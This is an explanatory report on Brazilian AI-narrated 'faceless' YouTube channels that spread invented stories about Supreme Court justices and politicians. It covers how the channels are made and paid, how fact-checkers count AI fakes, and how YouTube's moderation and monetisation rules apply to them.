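# Aos Fatos's Investigation of AI-Narrated Disinformation Channels on YouTube in Brazil, 2023–2024

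## What Aos Fatos investigated and what it found

In 2023 and 2024, the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos investigated YouTube channels that earned advertising income from false stories about politicians and about justices of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal, STF). The channels' operators used artificial intelligence to write the stories and synthetic voices to read them aloud.

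Searches did not find the original article. This report therefore lacks its list of channels, sampling method, audience figures and the stories it debunked, and every number below comes from other work. That work still explains much about the case, because channels of this type follow a common method that researchers and reporters have described in several countries.

### The fact-checker and its target

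Fact-checkers typically take a single circulating claim, look for the record that would support it, and publish a verdict with the evidence. Such checks about AI were still rare in Portuguese when Aos Fatos investigated the channels. An analysis in Tech Policy Press (2024) found an average of 1.8 a month in 2023 and 3.5 a month in January and February 2024 across nine outlets, including Aos Fatos. At that rate, checking one video at a time cannot keep up with a channel that can publish every day. It makes more sense to investigate who makes the channel's videos, what tools they use, and what money they earn.

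For *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers' Positions on AI Rules*, Aos Fatos reporters counted at least 83 visits by technology lobbyists to the lower house of Congress while a commission there was considering an AI bill. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 brazilian elections* (2024) credits Aos Fatos with finding that candidates who used AI in their advertisements on Meta's platforms used it mostly for jingles. Aos Fatos also uses automation itself, including a chatbot called Fátima. In *La inteligencia artificial en la lucha contra la desinformación*, Welter and Canavilhas (2023) studied how Aos Fatos and another checker, Lupa, used AI in fact-checking during the 2022 presidential election.

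Aos Fatos has published a company's answer in full as well as quoting from it, which helps readers judge its reporting. YouTube's *Íntegra do posicionamento* (2024), a statement sent to Aos Fatos that July, covers moderation staff, layoffs and election policy over several pages. It does not mention AI-narrated channels, so it should not be read as the company's reply to this investigation.

The political role of Brazil's supreme court, the STF, helps explain why the channels targeted its judges. The court has eleven members, whom Brazilians call ministers. They rule on the constitution and try senior politicians for crimes, and a single justice can issue an urgent order alone. Three of them sit at any time on the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), the court that runs Brazil's elections. In 2019, after attacks on justices and their families, the STF opened what is known as the Fake News Inquiry,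 which made it both a party to the national dispute over disinformation and a judge of it. Justice Alexandre de Moraes has led the inquiry and presided over the TSE during the 2022 election, in which Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva narrowly beat the sitting president, Jair Bolsonaro.

A justice is therefore famous, has strong enemies and holds real individual power. An invented story in which Moraes orders an arrest or bans something sounds plausible because he does issue orders on his own authority. Lupa counted the AI fakes of 2025 and found that 36 targeted Lula, 33 targeted Bolsonaro and 30 targeted Moraes, who never ran in the elections that made the other two famous (Agência Brasil, 2026). The count covers every kind of AI fake and a later year, so it is evidence about who gets targeted in general but only weak evidence about YouTube in 2023.

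The audience for such stories existed before the AI tools did. Pimenta's (2023) thesis on YouTube channels whose videos encouraged attacks on the STF described how monetisation had turned running a channel into an occupation. InfoAmazonia (2022) mapped more than 400 videos with false or distorted claims about the Amazon and its indigenous peoples. The videos had drawn around 70 million views. Five of the channels it analysed were among 14 that the TSE had already sanctioned over claims about the voting system. Several of those channels relied on a known personality to speak in their videos, which synthetic narration makes unnecessary.

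### Faceless channels

Brazilians call a channel with no visible presenter a *canal dark* or *canal sem rosto* (faceless channel). "Dark" refers to the hidden presenter, not the dark web. Torres (2025), in *A Nova Fronteira Audiovisual Sem Rosto*, defines these channels by the deliberate absence of an identifiable human on screen and lists their usual genres as horror stories, curiosities, "top 10" lists, tutorials, motivational talks, and alternative news or opinion.

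Most of this content is harmless, and the format is not evidence of deceit. Torres's main example is Incrível, a light entertainment channel owned by TheSoul Publishing, with about 18.4 million subscribers and 3.41 billion views on some 9,400 videos. Its videos explain life hacks and scientific facts with impersonal narration over animations and stock footage. People also stay off camera because they are shy, want privacy or lack decent equipment.

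AI increases how much one person can produce. Torres notes that automated research, scripting, narration and editing let an operator run several channels at once. Operators make political videos roughly as follows.

The operator looks for a subject that people are already searching for or arguing about. For news and commentary, Torres lists software that gathers headlines, summarises articles and measures the emotion in online text to find heated subjects. *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025), by the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes how interest in Alberta's separatist movement created a demand for videos, which makers of cheap AI content quickly moved in to meet and which an operator could meet without caring about Alberta. In Brazil, a week in which an STF justice dominates the headlines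 would offer the same opportunity.

**Script.** A language model (software that generates text from written instructions) turns the topic into several minutes of narration. If the operator asks for a dramatic confrontation, the model can write one with invented quotations and reactions, whether or not anything happened. The script may also be partly true. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of more than two dozen channels about the war in Ukraine that mimicked ordinary news and only occasionally inserted fabricated events. One video falsely reported that the port of Mykolaiv had been completely destroyed. Mixing true and false details slows checking, since a viewer who looks up one detail may well find that it is true.

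**Narration.** Text-to-speech software reads the script in a voice that need not belong to or resemble anyone. A deepfake, by contrast, makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. O Popular covered one such fake in a check by Comprova, a joint verification project of Brazilian newsrooms. Someone had used AI to make a voice like Moraes's attack the "coup-plotting vocabulary" of evangelical Christians and promise to ban phrases such as "lord of lords". Comprova found no public record of any such statement. A narrated channel could tell the same lie by having a neutral announcer say that Moraes had announced the ban. A tool built to detect voice cloning would then have nothing to compare, because the narration would not imitate anyone's voice.

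The videos are illustrated with stock photographs and old news pictures, which can be genuine. A viewer who runs a reverse image search on a photograph of the STF's courtroom will confirm what it shows, but not whether the video's story is true.

Maldita.es (2025), a Spanish fact-checker, described the formula for titles and thumbnails in a network of channels that set European leaders against Spanish politicians. The titles used an emoji, capital letters and a verb of humiliation. The thumbnails showed the two politicians face to face, usually in an AI-made picture, with a supposed quotation beside them. One title read "GIORGIA MELONI has just DEMOLISHED ZAPATERO in the EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT!" That video consisted of a synthetic voice over stock photographs. People who scroll past the thumbnail have already seen the false claim, but the view count doesn't include them.

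The operator uploads the video and starts on the next topic. Because the template stays the same, each new video takes little extra work, and losing one of several channels does limited damage.

### How the channels earn money

Monetisation means that YouTube shares advertising and other revenue with a channel it has accepted. To earn advertising revenue in 2023 and 2024, a channel needed 1,000 subscribers, plus either 4,000 hours of public viewing in the previous year or 10 million views of short videos in 90 days. It then had to pass a review. YouTube gave accepted channels 55% of the advertising revenue on ordinary long videos and paid them through Google's AdSense. Operators can also earn from paid memberships and from affiliate links, which pay a commission when a viewer buys something.

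Outsiders cannot see these payments, so they estimate them:

income = (paid views ÷ 1,000) × rate per thousand

"Paid views" are views on which an advertisement ran. The formula is easy to get wrong because two different rates have similar abbreviations. CPM is what advertisers pay per thousand paid views, before YouTube takes its share. RPM is what the creator receives per thousand views of any kind, including those without advertisements, after YouTube takes its share. Creator earnings are therefore CPM multiplied by thousands of paid views and the creator's 55% share, or RPM multiplied by thousands of total views.

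At an illustrative rate of R$1 per thousand, InfoAmazonia's 70 million views would earn creators R$70,000 if the rate is an RPM. If it is a CPM and advertisements ran on half the views, they would earn 35,000 × 0.55, or R$19,250, which is less than a third as much. The true rate is also uncertain, because it varies with the viewers' country, the subject and the time of year. These figures are not estimates of what those channels earned, let alone what the channels in the Aos Fatos case earned. They do suggest that published income figures deserve little weight when their assumptions aren't stated.

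### What would count as proof

The case against such a channel rests on four separate claims: the story is false, the voice is synthetic, a machine wrote the script, and the channel gets paid. The evidence for these claims varies widely in quality.

Falsehood is the easiest to establish because court decisions, arrests and votes in Congress leave records. If a video reports an order from a justice that appears in neither the Court's records nor any news coverage, the story is almost certainly invented.

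Identifying a synthetic voice is harder, but still possible. In the check of the fake Moraes recording, the AI consultant Pedro Burgos pointed out that sentences did not always end with the falling tone that marks a full stop, a common fault in audio generators. Such clues become less reliable as the software improves. Stronger evidence is the same voice, with the same odd pronunciation of a name, on several supposedly unrelated channels, or a match with a stock voice in a commercial product. A synthetic voice is not evidence that a story is false, however. Data Privacy Brasil found that candidates in the 2024 municipal elections used AI narration in their own campaign videos.

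The inference that AI wrote the script is the weakest of the four. Repetitive phrasing and very high output suggest it, but a badly paid human writer working from a template produces both. Torres treats Incrível's frequent posting, formulaic videos and impersonal narration as strong signs of optimised and possibly AI-assisted production, but notes that the company does not disclose any specific use of AI. A large studio with a style guide would look much the same from outside. When Google (2024) set out YouTube's labelling rules that March, it said creators would not have to disclose the use of generative AI for scripts, so a missing label is no evidence that a person wrote the text. Convincing proof would be something like a chatbot's stray reply left in the narration, or an operator's explanation of the process.

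An advertisement before a video doesn't prove that the channel earns money from it, because YouTube's terms allow it to place advertisements on channels outside its payment programme and keep all the revenue. A "Join" button for paid memberships is better evidence, since only channels that YouTube has accepted can offer one. But a channel with the button may still not receive advertising revenue, because YouTube opened memberships to some smaller channels that did not yet qualify for a share. Earnings records from the operator's account or confirmation from YouTube would show whether the channel receives it. The distinction affects who is to blame, because YouTube reviewed and then paid a channel in the programme, but may be the only one making money from advertisements on a channel outside it.

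### The limits of a case report

Even if all four claims hold for every channel in an investigation, they don't show how common such channels are. Reporters who search for false stories about justices find channels that publish them, and YouTube's recommendations then lead to more of the same, so the reporters can count these channels but can't tell what share of all channels they make up. Later investigations have the same difficulty at a larger scale. Toledo (2026), in *Os vídeos feitos com IA que erotizam a escravidão no Brasil*, identified at least 150 YouTube channels selling sexualised fiction about slavery, and Bortolon (2026), in *Fazendas de IA inflam pauta da extrema direita com 255 perfis*, reported for Aos Fatos on a network of Instagram profiles. Both counts are minimums. A comparison group can show how AI channels differ from others, which a collection of bad examples cannot.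 Machado and Silva, in *Caracterização Orientada a Dados de Canais de Inteligência Artificial Generativa no YouTube*, compared AI channels with other YouTube channels and found that the AI ones were newer and smaller, with more views per subscriber but fewer likes and comments.

The channels' operators are hard to identify. A channel with a synthetic voice and no presenter gives reporters no face, accent or name to trace, and since one person can run many channels, twenty channels might have twenty operators or one. YouTube knows whom it pays, but reporters usually don't, so they have trouble telling a political operation from a business that chose the STF because the subject is profitable. A channel could easily be both, since advertising income shows a financial incentive but doesn't rule out a political one.

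View counts provide almost no evidence of whether viewers believed the stories, because one person can account for many views and a view counts the same whether or not the viewer is persuaded. Some makers also present their work as entertainment, including the AI videos covered in Terra's *Canais no YouTube promovem novo jeito de desinformar* (2026), which put real politicians into invented plots. Viewers may differ in whether they take such a video as a soap opera or as news, and finding out would require a survey or an experiment with them.

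## What other counts and investigations show

Researchers' counts of fact-checks involving AI and reporters' investigations of networks similar to the one in the Aos Fatos case give different impressions of 2023 and early 2024. Fact-checkers published few or no articles about AI fakes in Brazilian politics, but reporters were already finding AI-made false stories with very large audiences on YouTube.

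### Counts of fact-checks

Google keeps a searchable index of articles by professional fact-checkers. For the Tech Policy Press analysis *New Analysis Reveals Scope of 'Fake News' Referencing or Produced by AI*, Tardáguila (2024) searched it for articles from March 2023 to February 2024 that contained "artificial intelligence" or "deep fake" in any of ten languages. Of the 509 results, 25 were in Portuguese and 19 came from Brazilian outlets. None of the 19 dealt with a photo, video or recording about national politics. Their subjects included a "demonic park" and a fake recording of the television presenter Luciano Huck that promoted a scam. Tardáguila, who founded the fact-checker Lupa, saw "no evidence that AI was used against the Brazilian Judiciary" or Congress.

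Taken literally, that contradicts the Aos Fatos case, but a keyword search could easily miss these channels. Suppose a synthetic voice announces that Justice Alexandre de Moraes has resigned. A fact-checker can refute the story by confirming that Moraes is still on the court, without mentioning how the video was made. The article would then contain neither search term. The index is also built around checks of single claims, so it might not include an investigation of a whole group of channels.

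In *Desinformação e inteligência artificial*, Barbosa and Silva (2025) counted 33 items on AI fakes published between March 2023 and March 2024, 18 by Lupa and 15 by Aos Fatos. Scams and deceptive advertising made up the largest group, with eight items, and five concerned national politics.

Two outlets yielded more items than seven Brazilian outlets had in Tardáguila's search. Five of the items were political, whereas Tardáguila found no political ones. The extra month explains little of the gap, because only two of the 33 items date from March 2024. Looser criteria may explain part of it. The articles Barbosa and Silva list as analysed include an essay about AI and local journalism, so some of the 33 may not be checks of a particular fake. Google's index may also lack some of the articles, or the articles may use other words for AI.

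Their notes on how the two outlets recognised AI videos suggest another reason faceless channels rarely appear in such counts. The checkers looked for speech out of sync with the lips, blurred faces, odd skin texture, and noses and ears that did not move, all of which require a face on screen.

Lupa's later figures are much higher. It recorded 39 cases of AI-made disinformation in 2024, or 4.6% of its checks, and 159 in 2025, or 25%. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) reports these figures from the first annual overview by Observatório Lupa, the organisation's research arm.

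The article describes the rise from 39 cases in 2024 to 159 in 2025 both as a 308% increase and as more than a tripling, which don't match. A 308% increase means the number of cases more than quadrupled, to about 4.1 times the 2024 total. The headline is probably based on misreading "308% more" as "3.08 times as many".

The share of checks involving AI grew even faster, by a factor of 5.4, partly because Lupa seems to have published fewer checks. The percentages imply about 850 checks in 2024 and 640 in 2025. If Lupa had published 850 again in 2025, the same 159 cases would have been 19% of them.

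Political cases rose most. According to Agência Brasil, a third of the AI content had an ideological slant in 2024 and almost 45% did in 2025. That works out to about 13 cases in 2024 and 70 in 2025. Brazil held municipal elections in 2024 and no regular elections in 2025, so a campaign cannot account for the rise. Some of the increase could come from fact-checkers looking harder for AI as the subject became better known.

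All these figures measure what fact-checkers chose to check, not what circulated. Checkers have limited staff, and they pick claims that are spreading, could do harm and can be tested against a record. A count of posts gives a sense of how much they leave out. Caniato (2026) reported in *Políticos e apoiadores postam mais de 400 conteúdos por dia* that Instituto Democracia em Xeque, a Brazilian research institute, found politicians and their supporters posting more than 400 AI-made items a day. That is over twice the number of AI cases Lupa recorded in all of 2025. However, the institute counted synthetic images and videos in general, and many of them may not have deceived anyone.

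### How AI channels differ from others

Machado and Silva, at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, compared 100 YouTube channels that openly said they used generative AI with 100 that showed no sign of it. They used ChatGPT to search for candidates and checked each one by hand. Every channel had at least 1,000 subscribers and had posted in the first five months of 2026. They collected data on 26,758 videos published from June 2025 to May 2026, and treated anything up to three minutes long as a Short, YouTube's short-video format.

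They took the median video of each channel and then the median channel of each group:

| Measure | AI channels, regular videos | Other channels, regular videos | AI channels, Shorts | Other channels, Shorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views per subscriber | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Likes per 100 views | 2.5 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Comments per 100 views | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

At these rates, a regular video on an AI channel with 10,000 subscribers would get about 3,500 views and 86 likes. On another channel of the same size it would get about 1,350 views and 89 likes. Advertising income depends on views rather than likes, so the operator loses little income when people watch without responding.

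However, the AI channels had greater reach only relative to their subscriber counts. Across all the videos in each group, the median AI video had 1,827 views and the median video from the other channels had 2,825. The median AI channel was under two years old, while the median comparison channel was about ten. A young channel whose videos YouTube recommends widely will have many views per subscriber because it has had little time to gain subscribers. When Machado and Silva divided each channel's lifetime views by its age in days, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

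The median AI channel published 1.2 videos a week, against 2.1 for the others, which doesn't fit the usual picture of AI channels flooding the platform. It also published less regularly, in bursts with longer gaps. The researchers think this could mean that creators were following trends. An operator with ten such channels would still publish a lot, but the study did not trace ownership.

These findings are hard to apply to false political stories in Brazil. All 200 channels were in English, and the AI group included only channels that declared their use of AI. People who pass off invented stories as news have reason to hide that use. Two-thirds of the AI group's videos were in YouTube's music and film categories.

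The comparison group is also a problem because it contained only channels that regularly showed real people. Viewers may like and comment on AI channels' videos less because AI made them, or because they have no presenter to respond to. A third group, of faceless channels made without AI, would help separate the two explanations.

### Investigations of similar networks

The AI Incident Database's *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Black Celebrities on YouTube* is entry 635 in a public catalogue of harms involving AI. It is based on one article, NBC News' *Fake news YouTube creators target Black celebrities with AI-generated misinformation* (January 2024). The reporter, Kat Tenbarge, reviewed 12 YouTube accounts that had spread false stories about dozens of Black celebrities, including Denzel Washington and the rapper Sean "Diddy" Combs. The accounts' thumbnails used manipulated pictures of the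 celebrities in lewd acts or fits of emotion.

According to a summary by Media Matters, a US media watchdog, the median channel had 21 million views in total. The six most-viewed channels must therefore have had at least 126 million between them, though these totals can include views of older videos of another kind. The celebrities were American and the stories were mostly scandal, but the method and date closely resemble those of the Brazilian videos.

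A later investigation by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, gives a better idea of the motive. It identified 26 YouTube channels that used false claims and AI-made material to profit from interest in Combs's trial. One of them, Pak Gov Update, had begun posting about Combs only about two weeks earlier. Its nearly 30-minute video about the rapper Jay-Z combined AI narration with television news clips and drew 113,000 views. The thumbnail carried a quotation that Jay-Z never said. A channel with that name has no obvious stake in American music, so the operator probably chose the subject because it attracted viewers.

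The closest Brazilian match dates from June 2026, when Estadão Verifica, the fact-checking unit of the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo*, mapped seven YouTube channels that used AI to invent stories about real politicians. Separate stories claimed that Moraes had resigned, that his STF colleague Flávio Dino had been found collapsed inside the court, that a government minister had fled to Bolivia with R$14 million in the boot of a car, and that a judge had cleared former president Jair Bolsonaro. Four of the channels were still online on 24 June, according to Terra, which republished the article.

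Three of the seven told viewers that the stories were fiction, but did so in the channel description or at the end of the text below each video. Someone who watches without opening the description sees a report that a justice has resigned and nothing to suggest that it is a story. This is a stronger objection than the one made by Everton Santana, a journalism researcher at the Federal University of Bahia, who argued that real fiction would not use real people. His argument goes too far, since satire and historical novels often do.

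Estadão Verifica reported that the channels had more than 2 million followers and 21 million views combined. The view total is oddly low for that many followers. One channel with about 220,000 subscribers had 14.5 million views. If it was among the seven, the other six averaged fewer than four views per follower, while the median AI channel in the Minas Gerais study had 199 lifetime views per subscriber. The view total may cover only some of the videos, or the operators may have deleted old ones or taken over channels that already had subscribers. Whatever the reason, the follower total is weak evidence of how many people watched the invented stories.

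Most of the examples would please opponents of the government and the STF, but this does not show whether the motive was political or commercial.

Politics is more prominent in the network of 255 Instagram profiles that Bortolon described for Aos Fatos in September 2026. Instituto Democracia em Xeque produced the figures, which Aos Fatos obtained. The profiles promoted the Bolsonaro family, attacked the STF and spread false claims about the election. They published or co-signed 1,204 posts, which drew 58 million views.

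That comes to about 48,000 views per post, but fewer than five posts per profile. Much of the work was distributing the posts. Instagram lets several accounts sign the same post, which then appears on each account's page and can reach all their followers. A network can therefore spread one AI-made item widely without making a new version for every account. On YouTube, an operator with several channels normally has to upload a video to each one.

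### From narrated stills to invented people

By 2026, makers of political content were also using AI to generate people who spoke on camera. *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* (Bortolon, 2026) describes videos, viewed 7.4 million times on TikTok, in which AI-generated "voters" announced their choice for president. *Google remove 46 canais do YouTube que usavam IA* (Barros, 2026) describes 46 channels presented by AI-generated doctors. Google removed the channels at the request of the federal government's lawyers.

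This changes what fact-checkers can test. They can use court records to refute a narrated story about a justice, but no record can settle a statement like "I am voting for this candidate." These videos deceive by suggesting that an ordinary citizen holds the view, and a large number of them could exaggerate a candidate's popularity. Visual faults again help checkers identify such videos, at least until the software improves.

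Operators can also make money from invented people in ways that they cannot from a voice over photographs. Toledo (2026), in *Perfis usam mulheres de IA em campanha por Flávio Bolsonaro e Lula*, found profiles of AI-made women campaigning for one or the other of these presidential candidates. The operators used politics to attract almost 7 million followers across the profiles and made money from them elsewhere, in some cases by selling adult content.

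The older format persisted. The YouTube fiction about slavery that Toledo had reported on that August promoted no candidate, and its makers used it to earn advertising money. Cheap narration still suits long videos, where YouTube can place several advertisements.

### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

The counts and the investigations both suggest that AI became more common in Brazilian political disinformation after early 2024. The counts are the better evidence, because reporters' interest in the subject also grew, so more investigations don't necessarily mean more channels. The timing also partly resolves the conflict over the early period. Only four of Lupa's items in Barbosa and Silva's study date from the first three months of 2024. If Observatório Lupa used similar criteria, most of its 39 cases for that year came later. AI fakes of the kind that checkers recognise, with a famous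 face or a cloned voice, may really have been rare in Brazilian politics when Aos Fatos began looking at narrated channels.

Other counts and investigations disagree about which platforms the problem appears on. Agência Brasil's summary of Lupa's findings names Facebook, Instagram, Threads, WhatsApp, X, Kwai and TikTok, but not YouTube, where reporters keep finding large AI channels. YouTube may be missing because fact-checkers often learn of a false claim from a message that a reader has forwarded. They may then record the app where the claim was spreading, even if it began as a YouTube video. A half-hour video with dozens of invented details is also much harder to check than a single picture.

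Motive is similarly hard to establish. Agência Brasil describes a shift from scams in 2024 to AI as a political weapon in 2025, but Lupa's categories classify fakes by subject, not motive. Lupa would presumably class a false story about Moraes as ideological whether its maker was a party activist or someone who had been posting celebrity gossip the week before.

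## How YouTube responded

Searches found no reply from YouTube to the Aos Fatos investigation, so it is unknown which channels the company removed, stopped paying or left online, or what reasons it gave. YouTube's published rules list the actions it could have taken, and later cases give some idea of what it does in practice.

YouTube has told critics at least twice that it could not assess videos they had not shown it. In July 2024 it complained that Aos Fatos had supplied no examples for a story about child safety. It made the same objection to NetLab, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, whose published study of misogynistic channels did not name them. Congresso em Foco printed that reply in full. The objection is reasonable only when reporters withhold links.

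### Rules on what can stay online

If the synthetic voice in the earlier example announced over genuine photographs that Moraes had resigned, most of YouTube's rules on false or AI-made content would not apply to the video. Google's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a compliance plan for the TSE ahead of that year's elections, sets out these rules in detail. Some of them may have been narrower or absent when Aos Fatos was investigating.

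The election misinformation rule covers false voting instructions, false claims that a candidate or elected official is ineligible, and calls to disrupt a vote. Google counts a false report of a death as a false claim about eligibility, so a video announcing that President Lula had died could break the rule. The same story about Moraes would not break it, because STF justices are appointed by the president, not elected.

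YouTube also bans manipulated content, meaning footage doctored to deceive viewers, if it creates a serious risk of grave harm. Google's examples include a clip edited to make a government official appear to have died. In the Moraes video, the photographs are real and only the narration is false. A related rule against passing off old footage as a current event might apply if the video presented a years-old picture of Moraes leaving court as his departure that morning. Even then, YouTube would have to decide that a false report of a resignation risked grave harm. It could more easily decide that about an invented order to shoot protesters.

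In March 2024, YouTube introduced an altered-content label for realistic material that makes a real person appear to say or do something, alters footage of a real place or event, or shows a realistic scene that never happened. An AI-made clip of Moraes clearing his desk would need the label. But an operator could tell the same false story in a generic voice over a real photograph of him and comply with the rule without labelling the video, because the photograph is real and the voice does not make any real person appear to speak.

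YouTube can now add the label on its own if its systems detect AI-made material or the file carries a digital record of its AI origin. Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose such material risk having their videos removed or losing their payments. Viewers can't tell from the label whether a video's story is true, because it only describes how the video was made.

YouTube's privacy complaint process has a similar gap. By July 2024 people could ask YouTube to remove realistic AI-made content that depicted them, and the current form covers cloned voices as well as faces. If YouTube accepts the details of a complaint, it gives the uploader 48 hours to remove or blur the material before reviewing the video. Moraes could use this process against a recording that imitated his voice, but not against an announcer who lied about him. The form also mentions the use of someone's name or picture without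 permission, but if YouTube applied that literally to judges, it would have to remove ordinary news reports about them too.

In 2026 YouTube added Likeness ID, which searches new uploads for AI-made copies of a person's face. Candidates and other public figures can enrol by submitting a face scan and an identity document. The tool would not help with a video that used only real photographs.

The spam policy comes closest to covering the channels in the Aos Fatos case. It bans using automated tools or generative AI to mass-produce similar videos with trivial changes. Google's example is channels that repeat the same music and AI-made images while software reads AI-written scripts aloud. The policy applies to networks of channels acting together, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading the videos across several accounts.

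The policy applies to repetitive content, whether or not it is true. A single invented story does not break it, and an operator who makes up a new one every day can argue that the differences between the stories are not trivial. A channel that used the same method to produce accurate news summaries would be just as likely to break the policy.

The spam policy also bans misleading titles and thumbnails, but only when they don't match the video's content. This rule does not cover a video titled "Moraes RESIGNS" that describes the false resignation.

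A justice can also report a video as defamatory through Google's legal removal form, which requires the exact address of each video and an explanation of why it is illegal. Defamation was the most common ground for removal requests from Brazilian courts and government bodies in the second half of 2025, accounting for 250 of 660 requests across Google's products. This route does address falsehood, but the justice has to list every video, and the channel's operator can keep uploading new ones.

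### Rules on who gets paid

YouTube sets stricter conditions for paying a channel than for hosting it. In July 2025, it renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and clarified that the rule included mass-produced videos. It said such material had always been ineligible for payment. During Aos Fatos's investigation, YouTube therefore already had grounds, by its own account, to stop paying channels that made their videos from a template.

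A year later YouTube expanded its guidance. According to Tubefilter (2026), it now lists three kinds of content for which a channel can lose its payments: generic or repetitive videos, "unsatisfying or off-putting" videos, and AI personas discussing sensitive topics. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) reported that the changes took effect on 16 July and made it harder for such channels to qualify. Tubefilter quoted a YouTube spokesperson as saying, "This is not a new policy." If the spokesperson was right, channels that lost their payments under the new guidance were already ineligible, and YouTube had been paying them despite its own rules.

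The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026) describes the categories in more detail. The first includes template-based videos with little meaningful variation, which fits many faceless channels. The second covers emotionally manipulative videos made to attract views. YouTube might extend it to outrage stories about judges, but the published examples are staged animal rescues. The subjects named in the third are health, finance and law, but a false story about a judge is not legal guidance, and YouTube may not regard an unseen narrator as a persona.

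YouTube stops paying a channel only if it has too much of this material, so a channel that mixes a few invented stories with many ordinary videos might still be paid. Demonetisation also leaves the videos online, and a political operator who never depended on advertising revenue has little reason to stop.

### The July 2024 statement

YouTube described its general approach to moderation in a July 2024 statement to Aos Fatos about a different report. Google had more than 20,000 content reviewers worldwide, including in Brazil, and YouTube said human judgement would remain central. AI systems look for possible violations, and reviewers confirm them. Automated systems first flagged over 96% of the videos YouTube removed in the first quarter of 2024.

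This division of labour works better for some violations than others. Software can recognise a video that resembles one YouTube has already removed, so it might spot a reused template. But the sound and pictures of the Moraes video would not show that he was still on the court. A reviewer would have to look that up, and would still need to identify a rule that the video broke.

The statement also said that YouTube had removed more than 770,000 videos in Brazil in the first quarter of 2024, up from 211,580 in the same quarter of 2022. YouTube cited this 3.6-fold rise in response to academics and prosecutors who feared that safety had declined. But removals can rise because moderation improves, people upload more videos, or more uploads break the rules. The figures also cover every kind of violation, so they do not show whether YouTube removed more political falsehoods, let alone more AI-narrated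 ones.

### The fake doctors

In 2026, YouTube acted against a large group of AI channels in Brazil. On 9 September, IstoÉ's *AGU notifica Google por perfis de IA com desinformação na saúde* (2026) reported that a federal task force and the AGU, which represents the federal government in legal matters, had identified 97 YouTube profiles in which AI-made figures posed as doctors. Anjos (2026) reported in *Governo identifica 97 médicos falsos de IA no Youtube e aciona Google* that some posed as other health professionals.

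*Brazilian Government Acts Against AI-Generated Fake Medical Content on YouTube*, an AI-written summary in an OECD incident database, reports that the government asked YouTube to remove or label the videos after BBC News Brasil exposed the problem. It describes the videos as aimed mainly at older people. Barros reported that Google had removed 46 channels by 1 October.

That is 47% of the number on the government's list, about three weeks after the notification became public. The other 51 may have received labels, which the government had offered as an alternative, or YouTube may have found that they broke no rule.

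YouTube had more rules to use against the fake doctors than it would have against the Moraes video. It has a separate policy on medical misinformation, its labelling rule covers realistic AI-made scenes, and its payment guidance mentions AI personas discussing health. That guidance had been in force for almost eight weeks when the government's list became public, but losing payments would not have taken the channels offline.

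The AGU also gave YouTube a list of fake doctors, which answered the company's usual complaint that it lacked examples. The AGU could do the same for false political stories, but that request would be more contentious than one about fake doctors. The AGU represents the executive, so if it asked YouTube to remove stories about Lula or his ministers, the government would be seeking to suppress claims about itself.

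### What Google promised the electoral court

Much of Google's 2026 compliance plan describes rules and reporting tools that already existed. In the plan, Google told the TSE that YouTube removes fake or automated profiles when its systems or users identify them. It also gave electoral courts an email address for sending orders and said that it applies its rules regardless of a creator's political position.

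According to the plan, YouTube normally removes the first offending video and issues a warning, which expires after 90 days if the creator takes a short training course and does not break the same rule again. The next violation brings a strike and a one-week ban on uploading. A second strike within 90 days brings a two-week ban, and a third can lead to the channel's removal. YouTube can skip these steps for serious spam or for a channel that exists only to break the rules.

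Google says about 94% of users who receive a first warning do not break the rules again. If that figure counts accounts rather than people, it would include operators who abandoned one channel and carried on with another. YouTube prohibits people whose channels it has closed from posting through other channels, but it has to link the accounts to enforce this. Payment records should help when the same person is paid through several channels.

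Google has refused election advertising in Brazil since May 2024. The ban prevents candidates from paying to promote videos, but ordinary companies' advertisements, which are the channels' main source of income, can still appear before false stories about candidates.

Google also told the court that videos breaking its rules account for less than 1% of views on YouTube. Of the videos it removed in the last quarter of 2023, 51.5% had no views and another 26.4% had no more than ten. These numbers suggest that when YouTube removes a video, it often does so quickly. They don't measure how many people watched false stories that YouTube never found or that broke none of its rules. The plan's table of removals by country lists 1,282,754 videos for Brazil, second only to India, but does not separate AI spam from other violations.

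### Whether enforcement follows pressure

YouTube defends its approach partly on the grounds of scale. People upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, so the company relies on software to find likely violations and uses human judgement to assess context. It also wants to allow legitimate uses of AI. Its head of trust and safety, Matt Halprin, told creators that AI-assisted videos are sometimes "great", as The Desk reported, and said the company was trying to distinguish people who use AI to improve original work from those who mass-produce videos for advertising money.

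YouTube also has a good reason not to ban false political stories outright. Its staff would have to rule on a huge number of disputed claims and would sometimes remove true ones. This argument is much weaker for a channel that does little except invent events, because a reviewer could check ten of its stories without settling any difficult political question.

Critics can point to several cases in which YouTube acted only after outside pressure. In late 2022, for example, it suspended payments to the channels of Jovem Pan, a right-wing broadcaster, over disinformation. Congresso em Foco reported that YouTube cited its own rules, but Jovem Pan was already facing a case at the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) over its election coverage.

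In early 2026 YouTube removed several large AI channels after Kapwing, a video-editing company, published a study of them. The channels earned an estimated $9.78 million a year, according to Gizchina's *YouTube Removes Major “AI Slop” Channels After Study Reveals Billions of Views*. Shortly before the removals, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had promised to reduce repetitive, low-value AI videos. Business Insider's *YouTube has a big incentive to nuke AI spam* suggests a commercial motive, since YouTube wants to persuade television advertisers that its content is high quality. Press coverage could therefore influence YouTube by worrying advertisers, even if no official gets involved.

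The fake-doctor removals followed the same pattern, in which reporters acted first, then the government, then YouTube. The expanded payment guidance was more than a month old when Toledo reported on the slavery fiction channels.

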